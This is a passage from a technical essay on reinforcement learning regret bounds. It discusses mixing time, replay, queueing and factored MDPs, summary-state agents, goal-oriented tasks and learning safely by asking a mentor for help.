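Another experiment in the same paper uses the ring of 16 rooms in which the agent can't affect when it moves on. It makes the time per room 25 times longer, which raises the diameter without adding states. If regret grew like √D, it would rise fivefold. After 100,000 steps, regret was lower with the longer times for four methods, falling for instance from 0.243 to 0.185 per step for on-policy Q-learning. It was 13% higher for Dyna and 27% higher for off-policy ρ-learning. The longer trips did little harm, as one would expect when the agent can't cause or prevent them.

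### Why frequent updates go wrong

Riemer and colleagues focus more on how learners use their experience than on the regret bound. A typical learner alternates between evaluating its policy and improving it. To estimate the policy's long-run average reward without bias, it needs observations from the steady state, which it reaches only after about one mixing time. If it updates more often, each update reflects whatever part of the environment it happens to be in, a problem Riemer and colleagues call *myopic bias*.

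Suppose an agent plays six Atari games in turn for 50 million steps each, using one neural network for all of them. An update based on the last 1,000 steps uses data from only one game, so it adjusts the network to suit that game, even if this makes the agent worse at the other five. When a game comes up again, the agent may have lost much of its skill at that game, a failure known as *catastrophic forgetting*.

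Riemer and colleagues cite a result that a learner that doesn't know an upper bound on the mixing time in advance needs on the order of the number of states S times the mixing time to get one unbiased sample from the steady state. On a 100 by 100 grid, where every policy's mixing time is at least 99, that is about a million steps.

Most learners avoid the wait through *bootstrapping*, estimating the value of a state from the estimated value of the next one. These estimates lag behind the current policy because some still describe an older one. Riemer and colleagues raise a stronger objection, claiming that bootstrapped improvements are certain to help only with the passing effects of the starting state, not with the long-run average.

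For average reward, that claim contradicts a standard argument. Suppose the old policy has average reward ρ and bias h(s), the temporary effect of starting in state s. The learner switches to a new action only where the reward plus the expected bias of the next state is at least ρ + h(s). When this inequality is averaged over the states that the new policy visits in the long run, the bias terms cancel, because the next states are the same states shifted by one step. The new average reward is therefore at least ρ. So an improvement step based on accurate biases can't lower the long-run average, although one based on heavily discounted values can. A long mixing time causes trouble because accurate biases take so long to learn.

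Mixing also affects how many steps of actual reward a learner should add up before it bootstraps, that is, relies on an estimate for the rest. *MINT* (2026) discusses an earlier result that this number must be at least on the order of the discount horizon or a version of the mixing time, whichever is smaller. With a discount factor of 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, so a learner in a slowly mixing environment can stop there, though it then largely ignores later rewards. The result holds only for a learner that evaluates the policy it is following, and the mixing time is hard to estimate from the learner's own data. *MINT* therefore instead uses a stopping rule that the learner can compute from samples.

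### What replay repairs

*Experience replay* reduces the bias by storing past steps in a buffer and training on random draws from it. With *reservoir sampling*, a buffer of a million steps holds a uniform random sample of everything the agent has seen, however long the run.

If games change on a schedule the agent can't influence, the mix of games in the replay buffer approaches the long-run mix, which removes the bias between games. Bias remains within each game, because the stored steps come from older and worse policies that visited different states than the current policy would. Riemer and colleagues suggest that removing the bias between games explains why replay has done well in experiments where tasks change independently of the agent. Replay would help less where the agent's behaviour determines which task comes next.

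Replay also can't supply games that haven't come up yet. If each turn uses a random one of the six games, the agent needs 14.7 turns on average to see them all, or 735 million steps at 50 million steps per turn.

### A thousand goals in one grid

To demonstrate myopic bias, Riemer and colleagues built a 10 by 10 by 10 grid in which every cell can be the goal. The agent sees its own position and the goal's, and earns 1 for each step that brings it closer. The best policy earns 1 per step. A random policy earns at most 0.5 on average, because at most three of the six moves help. They varied the number of goals from 1 to 1,000 and the time before the goal changes from 100 to 10,000 steps. For each combination, they trained a small neural network for 10,000 steps and averaged the results over 300 random sequences of goals.

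When the goal changed after every episode, the network learned a single goal almost perfectly. Its performance fell as the number of goals rose to 30, then recovered as more were added, probably because new goals increasingly resembled old ones. When there were many goals and the network trained on each for a long stretch, it did little better than moving at random.

The experiment can't separate slow mixing from lack of exposure. When each goal lasts 10,000 steps, the run covers only one goal, even if the final test includes 1,000. With 1,000 goals, the environment's diameter is at least 10 million steps, a thousand times the length of the run. The √(DSAT) bound doesn't apply to runs this short because it requires T to be at least DSA. The grid size also never changes, so the results show the harm of training on one task at a time but not how that harm grows with the size of the environment.

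### Fifteen billion steps

Riemer and colleagues measured return mixing times on seven Atari games joined into one environment and, separately, on five robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Swimmer). They ran each pretrained policy for a thousand times the length of a task to estimate its true average reward, then measured how long the running average took to come close to that estimate from various starting points. Return mixing time is defined by the worst starting point, but they reported the mean over starting points.

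With seven games of 10,000 steps each, the running average took more than 70,000 steps to come within 30% of the true value. Because the measured times had grown linearly with task length, Riemer and colleagues extrapolated to the design with six games of 50 million steps each. They estimated a mixing time of about 5 billion steps for an error of 10% and 15 billion for 5%. These estimates are for tasks more than 1,600 times longer than the longest one they tested, which lasted 30,000 steps.

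Random sampling explains much of the result. If the games' reward rates typically differ from the overall average by about as much as the average itself, the average over a single run of K random games has a relative error of about 1/√K. An error of 10% then takes 100 games and an error of 5% takes 400. The extrapolated figures correspond to 100 and 300 games. After seven games the error would still be about 38%, which also fits the measurements.

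The definition of return mixing time uses expected rewards, so this kind of chance variation should average out. Only the effect of the first game remains, and it shrinks like 1/K instead of 1/√K. Under the same assumption, it takes 10 games (500 million steps) to come within 10% and 20 games (1 billion steps) to come within 5%. The extrapolated figures are 10 to 15 times too high as mixing times. They are still relevant to a learner, which has only one run and can't tell whether a policy is good overall or did well only because the games were favourable.

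Neither figure measures the diameter, for which the schedule alone sets a minimum of 250 million steps.

### Longer memories and longer episodes

A longer memory can make a policy slower to evaluate, a trade-off that Riemer and colleagues studied in their 2024 work on context length. It also multiplies the number of situations the agent can face. An agent that sees one of ten symbols at each step and acts on the last three can face 1,000 different windows, and one that acts on the last six can face a million. The windows change like the digits in the ten-key lock, except that the agent may not control which symbol comes next. If the learner had to treat each window as a separate state, it would need at least a thousand times as much experience with the longer memory. Riemer and colleagues used transformers in their experiments, and these neural networks share what they learn between similar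 windows, so they can need much less.

Long episodes cause a related problem for language-model agents. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved research agents' results but made them use their tools many more times per task. Some episodes exceeded 256,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and large experiments became extremely expensive. In *FastCuRL*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained small reasoning models more efficiently by controlling the context length and choosing training problems by prompt length. *Earl* (Tan, 2025) presents a training system that redistributes work between processors as sequences get longer, which reduces failures on long sequences.

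In an older experiment with images of handwritten digits, *the effect of horizon length on scaling laws* reports that the samples needed are a fixed number, which depends on the task, plus a number proportional to the *horizon*, the number of steps over which an action's consequences play out. Doubling the horizon therefore less than doubles the samples needed, although this leaves out the added difficulty of rare rewards.

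All four measure tokens, tool calls or horizons, not diameter. Diameter is only loosely connected to episode length and can be much longer or much shorter. When every episode ends in a restart, an agent that can always reach a given state within one episode needs at most about two episode lengths to get there from anywhere. If even its best attempt succeeds in only one episode in a hundred, the trip takes about 100 episodes on average. An agent that reads 200 web pages in a single episode has a long horizon, but if it can return to its search results in one step, a wrong click sets it back very little.

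## What knowledge of an environment lowers the cost of its size?

The number of states S appears in √(DSAT) because the learner starts with no knowledge linking one state to another. In the 100-state environment from the lower-bound proof, the good action could be in any of 50 copies, and trying an action in one copy gives no information about the other 49. If instead the same action were the good one in every copy and the learner knew this, each trial would count for all 50 copies, the number of candidates would fall from 200 to 4, and regret would be about seven times lower. Adding more copies would hardly raise regret.

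*Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) uses the term *tabula rasa*, or blank slate, for a learner that knows little beyond the lists of states and actions. Such a learner needs at least on the order of SA steps to guarantee a near-optimal policy, which is impractical when S is extremely large. Knowledge shrinks the class of environments that the learner has to allow for, and the worst environment in a smaller class can be much easier. If the knowledge is correct, the learner can therefore have far less regret than √(DSAT) without contradicting the lower bound.

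### Queues

A queue that gains or loses at most one job per step is a *birth-and-death process*. If the servers can work faster than jobs arrive, the queue is rarely long, so it can take a very long time on average to fill up. Weber, Bušić and Zhu derive a lower bound on the diameter in *Reinforcement Learning and Regret Bounds for Admission Control*. With five servers that each finish half a job per unit of time, and two jobs arriving per unit of time, the diameter is at least 112 steps if the system has room for 20 jobs and at least 92,000 if it has room for 50.

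*Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (Anselmi, Gaujal and Rebuffi) studies a processor that serves jobs with deadlines. The learner chooses the processor's speed, and higher speeds use more energy. A job that misses its deadline leaves the queue and adds a fixed penalty. With S states, the queue holds up to S − 1 jobs, and the diameter is at least of order S^(S−2).

Suppose the queue holds up to nine jobs, which gives ten states. One job arrives per unit of time when the queue is empty, the arrival rate falls linearly to zero as the queue fills (as in their model), and a job expires after one unit of time on average. Even if the processor never serves a job, the queue takes 111 million units of time on average to grow from eight jobs to nine. The model takes at least ten steps per unit of time, so this ten-state environment has a diameter of more than a billion steps.

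UCRL2's general regret bound, of order DS√(AT), is useless at that size. But Anselmi and colleagues prove that a slightly modified UCRL2 has an expected regret whose main term is of order √(AT log(AT)). The factor in front depends on the range of the rewards and on how fast jobs arrive compared with how fast they expire, but not on S or D.

The proof relies on long queues being rare. Leaving the processor idle leads to longer queues than any other policy. Even under that policy, the queue in the example holds more than three jobs less than 1% of the time, and it is full one billionth of the time. UCRL2 therefore makes nearly all its decisions in a few states, whatever policies it tries. It learns little about long queues, but it loses little reward as a result because they hardly ever occur.

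The proof also uses the fact that each step changes the queue by at most one job. An error in a transition probability therefore matters only as much as the difference in bias between two neighbouring states, which grows at most logarithmically with the queue's length. In the general analysis of UCRL2, such an error can matter as much as the diameter.

The learner has to know in advance which transitions are possible and how large the rewards can be. The bound also has a second term that grows only like T^(1/4) for long runs but is multiplied by D². In the ten-state example, that term exceeds the largest possible loss for more than 10⁶⁰ steps. The theorem explains why a huge diameter need not matter, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of the regret.

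Weber and colleagues consider an operator who accepts or rejects arriving jobs, which fall into m classes with different rewards. Making an accepted job wait has a cost. Their algorithm, UCRL-AC, has an expected regret of order S log T + √(mT log T), where S is the number of jobs the system can hold. The second term doesn't depend on S or the diameter.

The operator knows the rewards, the waiting costs, and the number and speed of the servers, and has to learn only how often each class of job arrives. Every arrival provides evidence about these rates, whether the queue is empty or full, so the operator never has to steer the queue to a particular length to learn them. If there are as many servers as places, the dependence on S disappears. But the guarantee requires exactly optimal planning. With value iteration, a standard approximate method, the bound can grow exponentially with S.

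In simulations with five servers and room for 20 or 50 jobs, UCRL-AC generally had lower regret than four general-purpose algorithms, including UCRL2, except in the smallest and busiest system, where an algorithm that plans with randomly sampled models did better early on. UCRL-AC's advantage grew with queue size. The comparison favours UCRL-AC because it starts with knowledge of the rewards and servers that the other algorithms are not designed to use. All five algorithms had far less regret than the theoretical guarantees allow.

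### Environments made of separate variables

The state of an environment often consists of several variables, such as the conditions of the machines on a production line. In a *factored* MDP, the next value of each variable depends only on the action and a few of the variables. Osband and Van Roy give the example of a line where each machine can affect only its direct neighbours. If there are 20 machines with three possible conditions each, the line has about 3.5 billion states. But a machine and its neighbours have at most 27 combinations of conditions, so for each action the learner has to estimate at most 540 sets of probabilities instead of 3.5 billion.

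They prove a regret bound of order τm√(JKT) for environments that restart every τ steps. Here m is the number of variables, K the number of values each can take, and J the number of combinations that affect any one variable. Xu and Tewari (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, cover environments that never restart. Their bound is of order

D(l + m√W)√(LT)

where l is the number of separate parts that add up to the reward, W is the largest number of values a variable can take, and L is the largest number of combinations of variables and actions that affect any one variable or part of the reward.

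The panel of m on-off switches is an environment of this kind. Suppose each action tries to flip one switch and succeeds half the time, so the diameter is 2m. The learner doesn't know what the actions do, but it knows that a switch's next position depends only on its current position and the action. Each switch contributes its own part of the reward, and the total stays between 0 and 1. Then l = m, W = 2 and L = 2m. The table compares this bound with the best possible one for a learner that knows nothing about the structure. Both columns give the factor that multiplies √T, ignoring constants and logarithms.

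| Switches | States | Without the structure, √(DSA) | With the structure, D(l + m√W)√L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 450 | 2,200 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 29,000 | 12,200 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 59 million | 69,000 |

With ten switches, the factored bound is worse than the general bound, because it grows with D instead of √D and has an extra factor of m. Knowing the structure helps as the panel grows, since going from 20 to 40 switches multiplies the general bound by about 2,000 and the factored bound by less than 6.

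The learner has to know in advance which variables affect which. Xu and Tewari left open whether an efficient algorithm with guarantees exists for a learner that doesn't know this, and *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (2020) addressed that case later the same year.

Finding the best policy can take exponentially long even with a short description of the environment, so both papers assume a planning routine is available and count only the experience the learner needs. Xu and Tewari used an approximate planner in their simulations of small computer networks, where their two algorithms had less regret than an earlier one for factored MDPs.

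The diameter can also be misleading in environments like these. Xu and Tewari describe two identical rings of four states, where every action moves the agent one place forward or backward in each ring. With the states of each ring numbered 0 to 3, the sum of the two positions stays even or stays odd, so the agent can never get from (0, 0) to (0, 1), and the diameter is infinite. Yet the learner can easily learn each ring separately, and the bias span is at most the sum of the two rings' diameters, which is 4.

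Xu and Tewari define the *factored span* as the sum, over all variables, of how much the bias can change when only that variable changes. Their algorithm FSRL has a regret of order Q√(WLT), where Q is the factored span, so the diameter no longer appears in the bound. But FSRL has to optimize over a set of plausible environments while limiting Q, and they know of no efficient way to do that.

### An agent that keeps only a summary

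A robot in a city or a program on the web can't list or visit every state of its environment. In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) analyse an agent that compresses everything it has observed into one of a limited number of internal states. A fixed rule updates the internal state after each observation. The agent keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each internal state. It starts with optimistic estimates and plans further ahead as it gathers experience.

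Their regret bound depends not on the size of the environment but on the number of internal states, S, and the *reward averaging time* τ of the best policy that uses only the internal state. A policy's reward averaging time is the smallest τ such that, after any history, the policy's expected average reward over the next T steps is within τ/T of its long-run average. It is 20 for "always climb" on the hillside, and essentially the bias span for an optimal policy.

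If the internal state keeps everything that matters for the agent's decisions, the regret is at most of order

(√(SA) + τ)·T^(4/5) + SA·T^(1/5) + τ⁵

up to logarithmic factors. The exponent 4/5 makes learning very slow. On the 10 by 10 parking grid with the robot's cell as its internal state, S is 100, A is 4 and τ is 18. For the average loss to fall to 0.1 per step, the bound requires about 8 trillion steps, while the best general algorithms need on the order of 720,000.

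Suppose the building also contains 40 switches that turn on and off by themselves and don't affect the robot. A learner that treated every combination of cell and switch positions as a separate state would need 1.1 trillion times as many steps, or about 8 × 10¹⁷. A learner that tracked only the robot's cell would still have a guarantee of 8 trillion steps.

The size of the environment can still matter through τ. If the grid's sides are ten times as long, parking has a τ of 198 instead of 18, even if the internal state stays just as small. Dong and colleagues also show that the agent gradually catches up with policies that have longer averaging times. After T steps, its reward per step is within about ε of that of the best policy whose averaging time is at most ε·T^(1/5). For ε = 0.1 and 10 billion steps, that limit is only about 10.

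If the summary leaves out something important, the agent keeps losing reward no matter how long it learns. *Distortion* measures how much the best achievable value of an action can differ between two histories that lead to the same internal state. The agent's loss per step eventually falls to at most four times the distortion. In some environments, no policy that uses only the internal state can lose less than the distortion.

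This guarantee can easily become uninformative. Suppose the parking robot's sensors can't tell apart the two cells in each side-by-side pair. One cell of a pair is a step closer to the rewarding corner, so the distortion is about 1 and the bound allows a loss of 4 per step, although no robot can lose more than 1. A robot with these sensors could still find the corner and park there.

Dong and colleagues also simulated a service station where each customer pays $1. Fast service costs $0.50 per step. Slow service is free but takes longer and hurts the station's reputation, which reduces later arrivals. The agent discovered this delayed effect even though its internal state records only whether a customer is present. Over 200 simulations, it learned to earn more on average than two simpler agents that never switched from slow service.

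### Restarts and goals

Restarts limit the damage a mistake can do, so in environments that restart every H steps, H replaces D in the regret bounds. Knowledge of the environment's structure can also remove the number of states from the bounds. Anselmi and colleagues cite a model in which transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. Its regret bound is of order √(d³H³T), which doesn't depend on S, A or D. They point out that queues don't fit this model, because a few features can't describe their transitions.

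Many tasks end when the agent reaches a goal rather than after a fixed time. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues, 2020) shows that only the travel time to the goal matters in such tasks. Its *SSP-diameter* (for "stochastic shortest path") is the expected time to reach the goal from the farthest state by the fastest route.

The SSP-diameter can't exceed the ordinary diameter, and it can be finite when the ordinary one is infinite. For example, in the MiniGrid environment with a door that the agent can't close again, the agent can't return to states where the door was closed, but it can reach a goal behind the door from every state in a limited number of steps.

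If every step has the same cost, UCRL2 already works. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal and returns to the start, much like the delivery robot. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove a regret bound for this case that depends on the SSP-diameter, even when some states cannot be reached from others.

When costs differ, a learner that minimizes the average cost may never reach the goal. Suppose waiting costs 1 per step, while walking to the goal takes one step, costs 3 and ends the task. The agent should walk. But if it repeated the task, with a free step at the goal each time, walking would cost 3 every two steps, or 1.5 per step. Waiting forever costs only 1 per step, so a learner that minimizes the average would wait.

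Tarbouriech and colleagues' algorithm, UC-SSP, starts each episode with a policy that appears to have the lowest total cost. If the agent hasn't reached the goal by a deadline, the algorithm switches to policies designed to reach it quickly. After K episodes its regret is of order DS√(ADK), where D is the SSP-diameter. This bound assumes that the agent can reach the goal from every state, though the paper also offers variants that relax this assumption.

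Restarting a simulated environment takes almost no effort, but someone has to carry a robot on a real hillside back to the start. The regret bounds don't include that effort.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

On a hillside with a pit that the robot cannot climb out of, the diameter is infinite, and if nobody can rescue the robot, it cannot restart either. Slowly growing regret would not be reassuring there. If each mistake loses one unit of reward, a regret of √T allows about 1,000 mistakes in a million steps, and a single fall into the pit loses all later reward.

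Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and they try to maximize the product of these chances. A learner with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 rounds. The learner can ask a mentor for help a limited number of times.

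They prove that, in general, an algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a learner could learn in the standard setting, where no mistake is catastrophic, their algorithm's regret and rate of asking both approach zero as the run gets longer.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves a similar result for MDPs with irreversible transitions, infinitely many states and no restarts. The learner's regret and the number of times it asks for help both grow more slowly than T, so on average it loses less per step and asks less often over time. With infinitely many states, √(DSAT) would be infinite even without a pit.

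The learner manages this by applying what it learns in one state to similar ones. If it could not do this, it would have to ask for help in every new state, and with infinitely many states it might never stop asking. The method therefore needs a mentor who knows what is safe and a notion of similarity that separates safe states from dangerous ones. A robot that treated a ledge above the pit as similar to an ordinary ledge would not ask before letting go.
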